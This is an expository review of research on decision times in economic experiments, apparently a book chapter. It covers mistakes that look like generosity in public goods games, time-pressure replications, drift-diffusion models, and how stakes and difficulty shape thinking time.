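If fast players respond to payoffs, their choices should change when the best action changes. Most public goods experiments can't test this because their payoffs always favor giving nothing. Almost any mistake then looks like generosity, so fast players may seem more generous only because they make more mistakes.

### Why errors look generous

In the standard game, each of n players starts with an amount E and contributes some part of it, g. She then earns

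E − g + r × (total contributions of the group)

where r is less than 1 but more than 1/n. Contributing a dollar costs the player 1 − r and raises the group's total earnings by nr − 1. The selfish optimum is therefore to contribute nothing, while the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

The 21 laboratories in the *Registered Replication Report* put participants in groups of four, gave each person $4, and set r to 0.5. If all four contribute everything, each earns $8. If one keeps her $4 while the others contribute theirs, she earns $10 and the others earn $6 each. Each dollar she contributes costs her 50 cents and gives each of the others 50 cents.

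A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, so she can make a mistake only by contributing too much. Suppose everyone is selfish, but 40% of fast players and 10% of slow players misread the rules and pick an amount at random. Fast players then contribute 20% of their money on average and slow players 5%. An analyst could mistake this difference for intuitive generosity, although it comes entirely from misreading the rules.

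### A game in which some contributions hurt everyone

To separate the two, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, used games in which the contribution that maximized a player's own earnings was above zero. They tested 476 people across several variants. In the main ones, each member of a group of four had $10 and could contribute any whole-dollar amount. Each dollar contributed gave every other member 25 cents, but its effect on the contributor's own earnings varied by version.

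| Dollar contributed | Contributor's net gain, low version | Contributor's net gain, high version |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | +$1.45 each | +$0.12 each |
| 4th to 7th | −$0.25 each | +$0.25 each |
| 8th and 9th | −$0.50 each | −$0.50 each |
| 10th | −$3.25 | −$1.25 |

A selfish player does best by contributing $3 in the low version and $7 in the high version, whatever the others do. The group does best in both versions if everyone contributes $9.

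In the low version, a player who contributes $5 earns 50 cents less than she would at the selfish optimum, and each of the others earns 50 cents more, so she may be generous. In the high version, the same contribution leaves every player with 50 cents less, which neither a selfish nor a generous player would want. Recalde and colleagues therefore count contributions below $3 in the low version and below $7 in the high version as mistakes.

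In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Pittsburgh could take as long as they liked to decide. They had practiced with a payoff table that contained symbols instead of amounts, and timing began when they first saw the table with the amounts. Recalde and colleagues called students fast if they decided in less than the median time of 41.5 seconds.

A second experiment, with 80 students, changed the payoffs so that the tenth dollar also hurt the other members, which made contributing $10 a mistake too. A third used the same payoffs with 160 students, but required half of them to decide within 35 seconds and the other half to wait at least 35 seconds.

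The last experiment, with 76 students, again used constant returns and had no payoff table. Each student had $8, and the experimenters doubled contributions and divided them equally among the four group members. In the low version, a student earned the most by contributing nothing, as usual. In the high version, contributors also received a private bonus of 60 cents for each dollar they contributed, so contributing all $8 earned them the most.

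| Experiment | Selfish optimum | Average contribution, fast | Average contribution, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, free timing | $3 | $5.54 | $4.56 |
| First, free timing | $7 | $6.08 | $7.05 |
| Second, free timing | $3 | $6.22 | $5.00 |
| Second, free timing | $7 | $6.00 | $6.89 |
| Third, imposed timing | $3 | $5.85 | $5.43 |
| Third, imposed timing | $7 | $5.55 | $7.38 |
| Constant returns, free timing | $0 | $3.41 | $4.09 |
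| Constant returns, free timing | $8 | $2.86 | $6.07 |

In the first three experiments, fast students contributed more than slow ones when the optimum was low and less when it was high. None of the three differences in the low version is significant at the 5% level by itself, but their precision-weighted average is 83 cents, with a standard error of 34 cents. For the high version, the average is $1.27 in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 32 cents.

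Slow students contributed about $2 more when the optimum was high, while fast students' average contributions barely changed, and the direction of the change differed across the experiments. A small response is still possible. In the first experiment, for example, fast students contributed 54 cents more in the high version, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −$0.70 to +$1.70.

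Fast students also made more of the choices that hurt everyone.

| Experiment | Mistakes, fast | Mistakes, slow |
|---|---|---|
| First, low version | 3 of 41 (7%) | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| First, high version | 21 of 39 (54%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| Second, both versions | 20 of 40 (50%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Third, both versions | 40 of 80 (50%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| Constant returns, high version | 19 of 21 (90%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

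The mistake rate for the low version of the first experiment probably understates how often students went wrong, because only contributions of $0, $1 and $2 count as mistakes there. A student who contributes $6 without understanding the table counts as generous. Recalde and colleagues found that, excluding contributions of exactly $3 and $7, contributions had similar distributions in the two versions. Generosity is a poor explanation for this similarity, because contributions of $4 to $6 help others in one version and hurt them in the other.

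The third experiment shows that the difference in mistakes does not come only from careless people choosing to be fast. Students did not choose their own timing, yet the mistake rates were almost the same as in the second experiment. Five students missed the 35-second limit, so under the rules their contributions counted as zero and they received no payment. Recalde and colleagues kept these students in the analysis, but the fast averages are still very close without them, at $6.00 and $6.17.

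### How far the mistakes explain quick giving

Calling a choice a mistake assumes that the player does not want to hurt others. A competitive player might accept a loss if her opponents lost more. In the constant-returns game with the bonus, contributing a dollar earns the contributor a net 10 cents and gives each of the others 50 cents, so some of the 27 "mistakes" there could be deliberate choices by players who hate falling behind. This is much less of a problem in the high version of the main game, where withholding any of the fourth to seventh dollars costs every member the same 25 cents and leaves the player's relative position unchanged.

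The payoffs in the main games were also harder to read than usual. The table had 121 cells with two amounts in each, and fast students may not have finished reading it. Their decision times would then reflect how much of the table they had read more than how much evidence they had sampled about what to do. The constant-returns experiment partly addresses this concern, because its payoffs were simple to describe and fast students still hardly responded to the optimum. But the experiment was small, and its fast students did not contribute more than slow ones in the low version, so it did not reproduce the pattern that had suggested intuitive generosity.

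The fast students were also not choosing purely at random. Someone who picked any of the 11 amounts with equal probability would contribute $5 on average and make a mistake in 27% of choices in the low version of the first experiment. The fast students contributed more than $5 and made mistakes in only 7%. Perhaps they had a habit of giving a bit more than half and applied it without looking closely at the payoffs. A defender of intuitive cooperation could reasonably call such a habit an intuition. The experiments provide good evidence that quick contributions do not express a preference about the payoffs on the screen, but they do not rule out a generous habit that ignores those payoffs. The constant-returns games provide little support for such a habit, since fast students there contributed less than half.

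After the first choice, the students in the first three experiments played ten more rounds, with new partners and feedback each time. Average contributions fell in the low versions and rose in the high ones. Mistakes dropped from 49% to 16% of choices in the high versions, and from 11.5% to 1% in the low ones. Contributions usually fall in repeated public goods games, which could reflect growing selfishness or learning, but growing selfishness can't explain the rise in the high versions.

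In the constant-returns game with the bonus, however, students made no such progress. The share who contributed everything was a quarter at both the start and the end. Recalde and colleagues suggest that full contributors were put off by earning less than group members who kept their money.

### Chosen time and imposed time

These results are consistent with the prediction that slower choices are less often correct, because Fudenberg and colleagues derive it for a player who chooses when to stop. Under her stopping rule, her decision time depends on the evidence she has found. An imposed time limit ends sampling at a fixed time, regardless of that evidence. With a shrinking boundary, the same player's accuracy therefore falls with the time she chooses to take but rises with the time an experimenter allows her.

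A time limit produces a mixture of chosen and imposed times, since some players finish before it. Suppose a player's drift, noise and constant boundary all equal 1, and the limit does not change how she samples. If she has not reached a boundary by the limit, she picks whichever option is ahead.

| Time limit | Finishes before the limit | Accuracy if she finishes | Accuracy if cut off | Overall accuracy |
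|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13% | 88% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| 1 | 75% | 88% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 88% | 67% | 87% |
| None | 100% | 88% | – | 88% |

A limit of 0.5 lowers this player's accuracy by 12 percentage points because it forces her to answer in cases where she would have kept sampling. An analyst might not expect this loss, since without a limit she is equally accurate however long she takes. An analyst who kept only the choices she finished in time would find 88% accuracy at every limit and miss the loss.

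Coricelli and colleagues write that limited time makes choices fast but not very accurate, whether the limit is external or self-imposed. This is true of a player who lowers her boundary by deciding in advance to accept less evidence, but not of one who stops early because she has already found strong evidence.

In the free-timing experiments of Recalde and colleagues, only each student's first choice was timed, so the fast and slow choices came from different people. If fast students valued their time more, they would be less accurate than slow students even if each student was more accurate when she chose quickly. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a person's accuracy declines with decision time. The imposed-timing experiment instead measures what happens when people get more or less time for the same problem.

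### What else a limit changes

Players usually know about a limit in advance and can adapt to it. A player might lower her boundary from the start or gradually as the limit approaches. Either would make her less accurate, even on choices she could have finished well within the limit. The experimenter then sees the combined effect of less time and less caution.

A time limit can also change what a player looks at. If she reads her own payoffs first, a short limit may leave her no time to read anyone else's, and she will seem selfish because she didn't see what giving would achieve. In a public goods game, she may not have time to work out that contributing costs her money. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, raise the concern that time pressure may confuse players as a side effect.

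When an experiment forces players to wait, nobody knows how they use the extra time. A player may decide in the fifth second and spend the rest of the wait thinking about something else. A long wait may also let an emotion fade. Coricelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimm and Mengel in which people received an offer in an ultimatum game, then filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes before responding. These participants accepted many more offers than people usually do. Coricelli and colleagues think errors can hardly explain this, since there were only two possible responses. They seem to dismiss errors too quickly, because random errors push a choice between two options towards 50%, which would make rare rejections more common. Still, ten minutes is far longer than anyone needs to understand an offer, so fading anger is a plausible explanation.

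### People who answer too late

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more to a public good than people who had to wait at least 10 seconds. The original analysis left out the people under time pressure who answered too late, about half of that group. Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, report that none of their five experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, confirmed the finding. They attribute the original result to leaving out the late responders.

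Leaving out late answers can make average contributions differ between groups even when the time limit doesn't change what anyone contributes. Suppose half of all people are naturally quick and contribute 60% of their money, and the other half are slow and contribute 40%, whatever the experimenter tells them. Under time pressure, only the quick half answers in time, so the average among the remaining people is 60%. Almost anyone can obey an instruction to wait, so both halves stay in the delay group and its average is 50%, 10 points lower.

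The *Registered Replication Report* combined the results of 21 laboratories and 3,596 people, using a plan fixed in advance. Under time pressure, 66% of people answered too late, while only 7.5% of those in the delay group answered too early. The main analysis included everyone and found essentially no difference in contributions between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Including only people who obeyed the time rule brought back a difference of 10.4 points. The next table compares these results with the original laboratory study and Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. It shows the percentage of their money that people contributed under time pressure minus the percentage they contributed under delay.

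| Evidence | Everyone | Only people who obeyed the time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory study | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| 21 replications | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Time-pressure studies in Rand's meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |

About a third of people under time pressure answered in time. If those people normally contribute roughly 16 points more than the rest, selection alone would produce the 10.4-point difference. This is quite possible, because faster people also contributed more in the original correlational data.

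An analysis that includes everyone can underestimate the effect of a treatment that people ignore. But most people in the replications did hurry, even if they missed the limit. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, average times were between 11 and 16 seconds under pressure and between 22 and 34 seconds under delay. In the other, in India, both groups averaged a little over 40 seconds. Doubling the time people took therefore made no detectable difference to what they contributed.

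The timed page came after the instructions, however, so people could have decided before the clock started. If many did, the limit changed how fast they moved the slider more than how long they thought. The replications are strong evidence that this instruction does not increase giving, but weaker evidence about decisions that people really have to make in a few seconds.

Confusion does not seem to have hidden an effect. The difference was −0.6 points without the people who had failed the comprehension questions, and −2.2 points without those who had experience of similar studies.

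Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants that tried to promote intuition through methods such as time pressure and distracting tasks. They found a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but it depended on six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without those six, there was no statistically discernible effect. Asking people to follow their emotions may also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see, so those experiments are not a clean test of quick decisions.

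### Time pressure and a prior lean

An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects on different people. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, looked for such effects in dictator games, where a player's beliefs about others don't matter. Each of 102 people made 200 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. In one, the chooser could take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. People had unlimited time for 100 choices, had at most 2 seconds for 50, and had to wait 10 seconds before making the other 50.

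Chen and Krajbich estimated how generous each person was in each condition. People who were generous when they had unlimited time became more generous under time pressure, and people who were selfish became more selfish (p = 0.02 and 0.04). Delay made the selfish people less selfish (p = 0.004). The generous people became less generous with delay, but this change could have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

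A drift-diffusion model without an initial lean predicts the opposite for time pressure. If pressure lowers the boundary, noise has more influence and everyone's choices move towards 50%. But if people start with a lean towards the option they usually prefer, they start closer to choosing it when the boundary is lower. The next table shows how often four players give when time pressure lowers the boundary from 1 to 0.5, with noise equal to 1.

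| Initial lean | Drift | Gives, boundary of 1 | Gives, boundary of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 towards giving | 62% | 56% |
| None | 0.25 towards keeping | 38% | 44% |
| 0.2 towards giving | 0.25 towards giving | 71% | 75% |
| 0.2 towards giving | 0.25 towards keeping | 48% | 65% |

The first two players become less predictable under time pressure. The third becomes more generous, like the generous people in the experiment. The fourth slightly prefers keeping when she has enough time, but under pressure she mostly gives, because she starts nearer the boundary for giving and often reaches it before the evidence can overcome this initial bias.

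To check this explanation, Chen and Krajbich estimated each person's starting point using only the choices made with unlimited time. They then compared these starting points with each person's shift between the time-pressure and delay conditions. Of the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than under delay, 40 had a starting point closer to the selfish option. Of the 46 who were more generous under pressure, 30 had a starting point closer to the generous option. This evidence is fairly convincing because the starting points and the shifts come from different choices.

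It is less clear what the starting point represents. The amounts changed on every trial, so people had to read at least some of them to know which option was the generous one. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people first scan their own payoffs to see which option is better for them. The "initial" lean would then come after some reading. People might also have followed a simple rule for the block of fast choices, such as always taking the larger amount for themselves. They did not all ignore the size of the payoffs, though, because even with a 2-second limit they decided faster when their preference was stronger.

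The evidence about delay is weaker. Chen and Krajbich acknowledge that they can't observe true decision times in that condition, because many people had probably decided before the 10 seconds were up and then responded at a more or less random moment. Time limits also distort the distribution of recorded times so much that they fitted the model only to choices with unlimited time, so they did not directly estimate how time pressure changes the boundary.

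If pressure had the same amplifying effect in public goods games, contributions should be more spread out under pressure, even if the average stayed the same. The results from the 21 laboratories show no sign of this, as the standard deviation of contributions was larger under pressure in 9 laboratories and larger under delay in 12. Opposite effects on generous and selfish people are therefore unlikely to explain why pressure had no average effect, at least when the limit is 10 seconds and people have already read the instructions.

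### Limits when one option is more attractive

The second player in the table shows another difficulty with time pressure experiments. She has no intuitive pull towards giving and usually prefers to keep, but she gives more often under pressure because she makes more errors. An increase in giving is good evidence of an intuitive pull only if people would otherwise give more than half the time, because errors alone would then make giving less common.

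The same reasoning makes a result of zero harder to interpret. In 18 of the 21 laboratories, people in the delay group contributed more than half of their money on average. If time pressure made choices noisier, average contributions should have fallen towards half, and a small intuitive tendency to give more could have offset this fall. The comparison is only approximate, since people chose an amount on a slider instead of one of two options.

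Experimenters can address the problem by varying how attractive the generous option is. Merkel and Lohse (2018), in *Is fairness intuitive?*, did this in two-player, two-option dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas. They used the drift-diffusion model to identify the situations in which an increase in fair choices under time pressure would be unambiguous evidence that fairness is intuitive. People then chose under time pressure or delay in games where choosing the fair option was more or less difficult. Time pressure did not consistently increase fair choices in the situations where it should have if fairness were intuitive.

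## Difficulty, ability and stakes

Experimenters who make a choice harder usually expect people to take longer and make more mistakes. In simple choices, slow answers are less often correct. Fudenberg and colleagues cite Swensson (1972) and Luce (1986), who reported this pattern under normal conditions and the opposite when researchers gave people a reason to hurry. But in games that take several steps of reasoning to solve, slower players often choose better, just as slow students made fewer mistakes in the unusual public goods games.

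### Slow players in guessing games

In guessing games like the one Rubinstein timed, the player closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins. With a fraction of two-thirds, a level 1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, and a level 2 player expects others to guess 33 and so guesses 22. Each further level lowers the guess, and in the only Nash equilibrium everyone picks 0.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) had people play a guessing game once and assigned each player to the level that best matched her number. Players at higher levels took longer to decide. *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (Gill and Prowse, 2022) describes this result and a similar one by Coibion and colleagues, in which people who thought for at least 20 seconds clustered on exactly the numbers the levels predict.

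These studies compare different people, so the slow ones may simply be more careful or more interested. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) instead followed each person's guess as it changed. Players could switch numbers at any time during a round, and the computer paid them for the number they had selected at a randomly drawn second. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) use the same method in *Complex for Whom?* and explain that, because any second might count, a player should immediately select her best guess and revise it as soon as she thinks of a better one. In the 2015 experiment, the players the researchers classed as sophisticated lowered their numbers as they thought longer. This is better evidence that thinking itself changes guesses, at least for those players.

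A lower guess isn't always better, because a player who guesses 0 loses if everyone else guesses about 30. Gill and Prowse therefore looked at who won. Their 780 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a target of 70% of the group's average and a prize of $6 per round. They had up to 90 seconds per round, took 27 on average, and saw one another's numbers afterwards. Students who averaged a minute longer per round won 6 percentage points more of their rounds and earned 38 cents more per round. A minute is a very large difference when the average is 27 seconds. Ten extra seconds was associated with winning about one percentage point more rounds.

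### Thinking longer than usual

The same students did worse when they thought for longer than usual. Gill and Prowse sorted rounds into 11 situations by what had just happened, such as a win with the middle of the three numbers, and compared each student's rounds within the same situation. When a student took a minute longer than she usually did, her chance of winning fell by 6 percentage points and her earnings fell by 27 cents. She was also more likely to raise her number and less likely to choose 0. The estimates are not very precise (the standard error for winning is 2.8 points).

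Gill and Prowse think that students found some decisions harder than others, even within one situation, and took longer on the harder ones. They caution against concluding that students would have done better if forced to decide faster. They also point out that sampling models predict the same pattern, because in these models a player decides quickly when her evidence is clear.

The within-person result suggests that deep reasoning does not by itself make slow choices better. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) supports this with data from chess, where players think many moves ahead. Move quality fell with decision time. Players with more time left on the clock took longer and chose better moves for a given decision time, as we would expect if they lose less by thinking longer.

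### Paying for each step of reasoning

Gill and Prowse also used decision times to measure how complex each situation was. Students took 15 seconds on average after all three players had chosen 0, and 30 seconds after winning with the middle number. About 63% of students varied their decision time a lot with the situation, while the rest hardly varied it. But this measure works only if people think longer in more complex situations, which they may not do if thinking takes effort.

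In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model a player who weighs the expected gain from each further step of reasoning against the effort it requires, and stops when the effort outweighs the gain. Her depth of reasoning is therefore a choice, whereas in the usual level-k model it is a fixed trait. Raising the stakes increases the value of each step, so she may take more of them.

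Alaoui and Penta later extended the theory to decision times. If the problem becomes harder, each step takes longer, but the player may take fewer steps. Suppose the first step is worth 10 to her, the second 4 and the third 1, and every five seconds of thinking subtracts 1 from her gain.

| Time per step | Cost per step | Steps taken | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 2 | 20 seconds |
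| 15 seconds | 3 | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 5 | 1 | 25 seconds |
| 55 seconds | 11 | 0 | 0 seconds |

As a decision gets harder, a player's total thinking time first rises and then falls. According to Alaoui and Penta, it keeps rising instead if the time she saves by dropping steps of reasoning never exceeds the extra time she spends on the remaining steps. Gill and Prowse's findings fit the theory if this condition holds, because a student who finds a decision hard then thinks for longer but completes fewer steps.

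### Raising the stakes

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2026), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, tested whether people think longer when more is at stake. They recruited 1,714 people online, each of whom played one game once, with no time limit. A player's points were her percentage chance of winning a prize. The prize was $22 for some players and $2.50 for others, and everyone who missed it got $2. Winning was therefore worth an extra $20 at high stakes and 50 cents at low stakes, a fortyfold difference.

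The experimenters varied a player's stakes separately from her opponent's. A player with high stakes might face an opponent with low stakes. The opponent's pay depended on a third person, who also had low stakes, so the opponent had no reason to react to the first player's prize.

In the harder of two games, a player earned the following points:

| | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 2 | Opponent picks 3 | Opponent picks 4 |
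|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks 1 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Player picks 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Player picks 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Player picks 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Action 4 always earns less than action 3. If the player assumes that her opponent sees this and avoids action 4, action 2 always earns more than action 3. If she then rules out action 3, action 1 earns more than action 2. She needs three rounds of elimination to reach action 1, the equilibrium. In the easier game, action 1 earns 80 against action 3, and action 2 earns 80 against action 4, so two rounds are enough.

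Players took about 45% longer to decide in both games when their own stakes were higher. The experimenters assigned stakes at random, so the effect is causal. The next table shows how the higher stakes changed choices, in percentage points.

| Share of people who chose | Easier game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium action | +20 | −1 |
| An action that another always beats | −13 | −5 |
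| A best response to their stated belief | +21 | +16 |

The opponent's stakes had much weaker effects on choices, though in the harder game they lengthened decisions by almost 20%.

In Gonçalves's sampling equilibrium, raising payoffs has the same effect as lowering the cost of observations, and brings forward-looking players closer to Nash equilibrium. Higher stakes had no such effect in the harder game, and Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that incentives do less in complex games. But in that game the equilibrium action earned less than action 2 against opponents' actual choices. The averages were 34 and 48 points when opponents had low stakes, and 44 and 46 when both sides had high stakes. People with high stakes chose action 2 more often, so their extra thinking seems to have led them towards a more profitable choice.

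People who took twice as long to decide were also 11 percentage points more likely to choose the best response to actual play in the easier game, and 8 points more likely in the harder one. Each person played once, so this comparison is between people. Controlling for decision time reduces the effect of stakes on these best responses by roughly 30%. Longer thinking may therefore explain part of the effect, but only if slow and fast people don't differ in other ways that affect their choices.

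Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also reanalyzed data that Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier collected on 11–20 games. In the basic version, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus if she asked for exactly one less than her opponent. A larger bonus lengthened decisions in five of eight versions of the game, shortened them in two and made no difference in one.

### When harder problems take less time

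In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) shows that a standard sampling model can explain why decision time rises with difficulty in some settings and falls in others. He measures how easy a problem is by its signal-to-noise ratio r, the drift divided by the noise. If the player's boundary is fixed, a harder problem always takes longer on average, as in the earlier formulas. But a player who can see that a problem is hard may decide it isn't worth much effort and so stop sooner.

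Suppose that two options are equally likely to be the better one, that a correct choice is worth 1 more than a wrong one, and that a unit of time costs 1 (a scaled cost of 1/4 in Gonçalves's notation). Let L be the log odds at which the player stops, so that she stops when one option is exp(L) times as likely as the other to be correct. Then

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

Mean time = L × tanh(L/2) / (2r²)

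The formula for time follows from the same reasoning as before, because the log odds move towards the correct option by an average of 2r² per unit of time.

To find the best L, Gonçalves uses the fact that under an optimal rule, the value of continuing must join the value of stopping without a kink. In this symmetric case, his condition becomes

r² = sinh(L) + L

where sinh(L) is half the difference between exp(L) and exp(−L). The right side grows with L, so a player demands more certainty when the problem is easier.

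The next table shows three problems. The accuracy column is for a player who adjusts L to each problem. The fixed boundary is the best one for the middle problem. The last column shows what happens if a correct choice is worth 4 instead of 1 and the player adjusts L.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy | Mean time, adjusting | Mean time, fixed boundary | Mean time, adjusting, four times the stakes |
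|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (L = 0.5) | 62% | 0.060 | 0.168 | 0.537 |
| 2.37 (L = 2) | 88% | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.306 |
| 5.59 (L = 4) | 98% | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.087 |

The player who adjusts takes almost as long on the easiest problem as on the hardest, though she is almost certain of her answer on the easiest and close to guessing on the hardest. To reach 88% accuracy on the hardest problem, she would need 0.75 units of time on average. Her payoff net of time would then be 0.13, compared with 0.50 for guessing immediately and 0.56 for stopping at 62% accuracy, as she does.

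In this symmetric case, mean time peaks at the difficulty where the player is right about 87% of the time, whatever the penalty for delay. If she is right less often than that, a harder problem should make her faster. Higher stakes lead her to attempt harder problems before giving up, which moves the peak toward greater difficulty. With four times the stakes, time increases with difficulty across the three problems, so an analyst who ranked them by time would order them correctly at the higher stakes but not at the original ones.

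The average times reported by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves weakly support this. When both players had low stakes, people took 55 seconds in the harder game and 66 in the easier one. When both had high stakes, they took 114 seconds in the harder game and 97 in the easier one. But people with low stakes whose opponents had high stakes were slower in the harder game (70 seconds against 62), so the evidence is mixed. The effect of stakes on time was also smaller than in the model, where raising the stakes fortyfold would double the mean time even for the easiest problem in the table. People took only about 45% longer. The recorded times included reading the payoffs and entering beliefs, which probably explains some of this gap.

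The rise and fall does not depend on the details of the drift-diffusion model. Gonçalves shows that decision time can't keep rising with difficulty in a broad class of models in which information is costly and decision time increases with the total cost people incur. That total is close to zero when information is nearly free, and it is zero when information is so costly that people acquire none. Without further assumptions, though, decision time may peak more than once between these extremes.

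### Can players see how hard a problem is?

According to the abstract of the revised version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2026), decision time rises with difficulty if the player does not adjust her stopping rule. If she observes the difficulty beforehand and adjusts optimally, decision time rises and then falls as difficulty increases. In many perception experiments, easy and hard trials come in random order without warning, so an observer has little chance to adjust before each one. This may be why Palmer and colleagues could fit the same boundary to every level of difficulty.

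The condition also matters for judging whether people use their time well. Researchers had concluded from earlier experiments that people spend too long on hard trials with little reward. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) objects that those experiments mixed easy and hard trials without any cue to which was which. A person who can't tell them apart might do best with a single boundary that shrinks over time, and would still spend longer on the hard trials.

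Players in games probably fall between these cases. They can see that a payoff matrix is large, but may discover only after some thought that their opponent is hard to predict. Even when Descamps and colleagues told students exactly how informative the evidence was and what it cost, the students adjusted their sampling much less than they should have. We might therefore expect decision times to fall less on very hard problems than they do in the table.

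### Faster on easy problems, slower on hard ones

Gonçalves derives a parallel result for ability. He lets the player choose how much effort to exert and assumes that effort is less of a burden to a more able player. The more able player exerts more effort, and in his model she ends up with the same burden per unit of time but clearer evidence. Greater ability therefore has the same effect as an easier problem. A more able player always chooses more accurately, but she is faster on easy problems and slower on hard ones, where less able players give up sooner.

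Suppose that an abler player's signal-to-noise ratio is always twice that of a less able one. On a hard problem, the ratios are 2 and 1, and on an easy problem they are 6 and 3. With the original stakes, the mean times and accuracies are:

| | Hard problem | Easy problem | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able player | 0.059 (62% correct) | 0.122 (93% correct) | 0.090 |
| Abler player | 0.134 (83% correct) | 0.056 (98% correct) | 0.095 |
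| Average time | 0.096 | 0.089 | |

The less able player takes twice as long on the easy problem as on the hard one, while the more able player takes twice as long on the hard one. Pooling the players makes the two problems seem to take about equally long, and pooling the problems makes the players seem about equally fast, even though each player responds strongly to difficulty.

Gill and Prowse found no relation between students' average decision times and their scores on a Raven test, a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Their data suggest a slightly different explanation from opposite effects of this kind, though such effects could also produce this result. Students with higher scores were more likely to reason at level 2 or above, and students who did so tended to take longer. Among students at the same level, those with higher scores were slightly faster, but that difference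 could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence from tests and reasoning tasks

Agranov and colleagues tested both of Gonçalves's predictions. They had 976 people complete various tasks using the random-second payment method. In the treatments with two options per task, five tasks had a correct answer. The easiest was a choice between two lotteries, one paying $15 or $7 with equal probability and the other paying $3 or $1 with equal probability. In the hardest, the participant voted with two computers on whether a ball was red or blue, knowing that it was red with probability 70%. The computers always voted red for a red ball and voted at random for a blue one. The participant's vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so the correct vote was blue.

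Decision time did not rise steadily as the tasks became harder, which fits Gonçalves's model. People's confidence didn't vary consistently with difficulty either, so it can't simply replace time as a measure. But the five tasks differ in much more than difficulty. For example, a voting problem and a pair of lotteries require different amounts of reading, and five tasks are too few to separate the effect of reading from the effect of difficulty.

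In their online appendix, Agranov and colleagues classify the 21% of people who solved all five tasks as high in ability. These people were faster than the others on the easiest task and slower on the hardest, as the model predicts. Part of this result may come from the classification itself. The high-ability group includes only people who solved the hardest task, so if thinking longer helps anyone solve it, the group will tend to include people who thought longer. A measure of ability independent of these tasks would allow a stronger test.

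In *Sometimes More Is Better, and Sometimes Less Is Better*, Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) asked people to complete three-by-three grids of shapes by working out the rules that connect them. People had to construct the missing cell themselves, so they spent no time comparing ready-made answers. Becker and colleagues separated items by difficulty and people by ability, which avoids the pooling problem. Fast answers tended to be correct on easy items, and slow answers on hard ones. The switch from fast to slow came at a lower difficulty for less able people, as we would expect from Gonçalves's model, since an item that is easy for one person can be hard for another.

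Becker and colleagues instead suggest that people solve easy items more or less automatically, while hard items place a heavy load on working memory and benefit from careful, controlled work. Both accounts predict that the relation between time and accuracy reverses, so the reversal is not evidence for one over the other.

Gonçalves also cites a study of belief updating by Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer, who found that quick choices were better in simple situations and worse in more complicated ones. This pattern fits his model only if people or problems differ. In the model, one player facing one problem has constant boundaries, so her quick and slow choices are equally accurate. Fast choices do worse on hard problems because many come from people who found the problem so hard that they gave up early.

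The reversal is not a reliable guide to individual choices. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relation between the extra time a person took and their accuracy. The relation may depend on difficulty, but time usually predicted accuracy only weakly. People whose speed varied more from one answer to the next also tended to be less able.

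### Measuring difficulty with a small subsidy

An analyst who knows the correct answers can measure difficulty by counting mistakes. In many games she doesn't know them, because the best action depends on the player's tastes and beliefs. Gonçalves proposes paying people slightly more for choosing a particular option, whether or not it is the right one, and measuring how much more often they choose it. A player who is almost certain of the answer will rarely change her choice for a few cents, but one who is close to guessing often will. He proves that, in his model, the same small subsidy shifts choices more when the problem is harder.

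Suppose that a correct choice earns $1 more than a wrong one. Without a subsidy, people choose option b half the time on each of the three problems. Adding 5 cents for choosing b raises that share by about 9.4 percentage points on the hardest problem (signal-to-noise ratio 1.01), 1.1 on the middle one (2.37) and 0.1 on the easiest (5.59). Responses to the subsidy therefore distinguish the two problems that took equally long.

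The method needs a lot of data, however. An analyst would need roughly 900 choices in each of four conditions (each problem with and without the subsidy) to have an 80% chance of telling the hardest problem from the easiest at the 5% level. Telling the middle problem from the easiest would take more than 80,000. The method works best for identifying problems that people nearly give up on.

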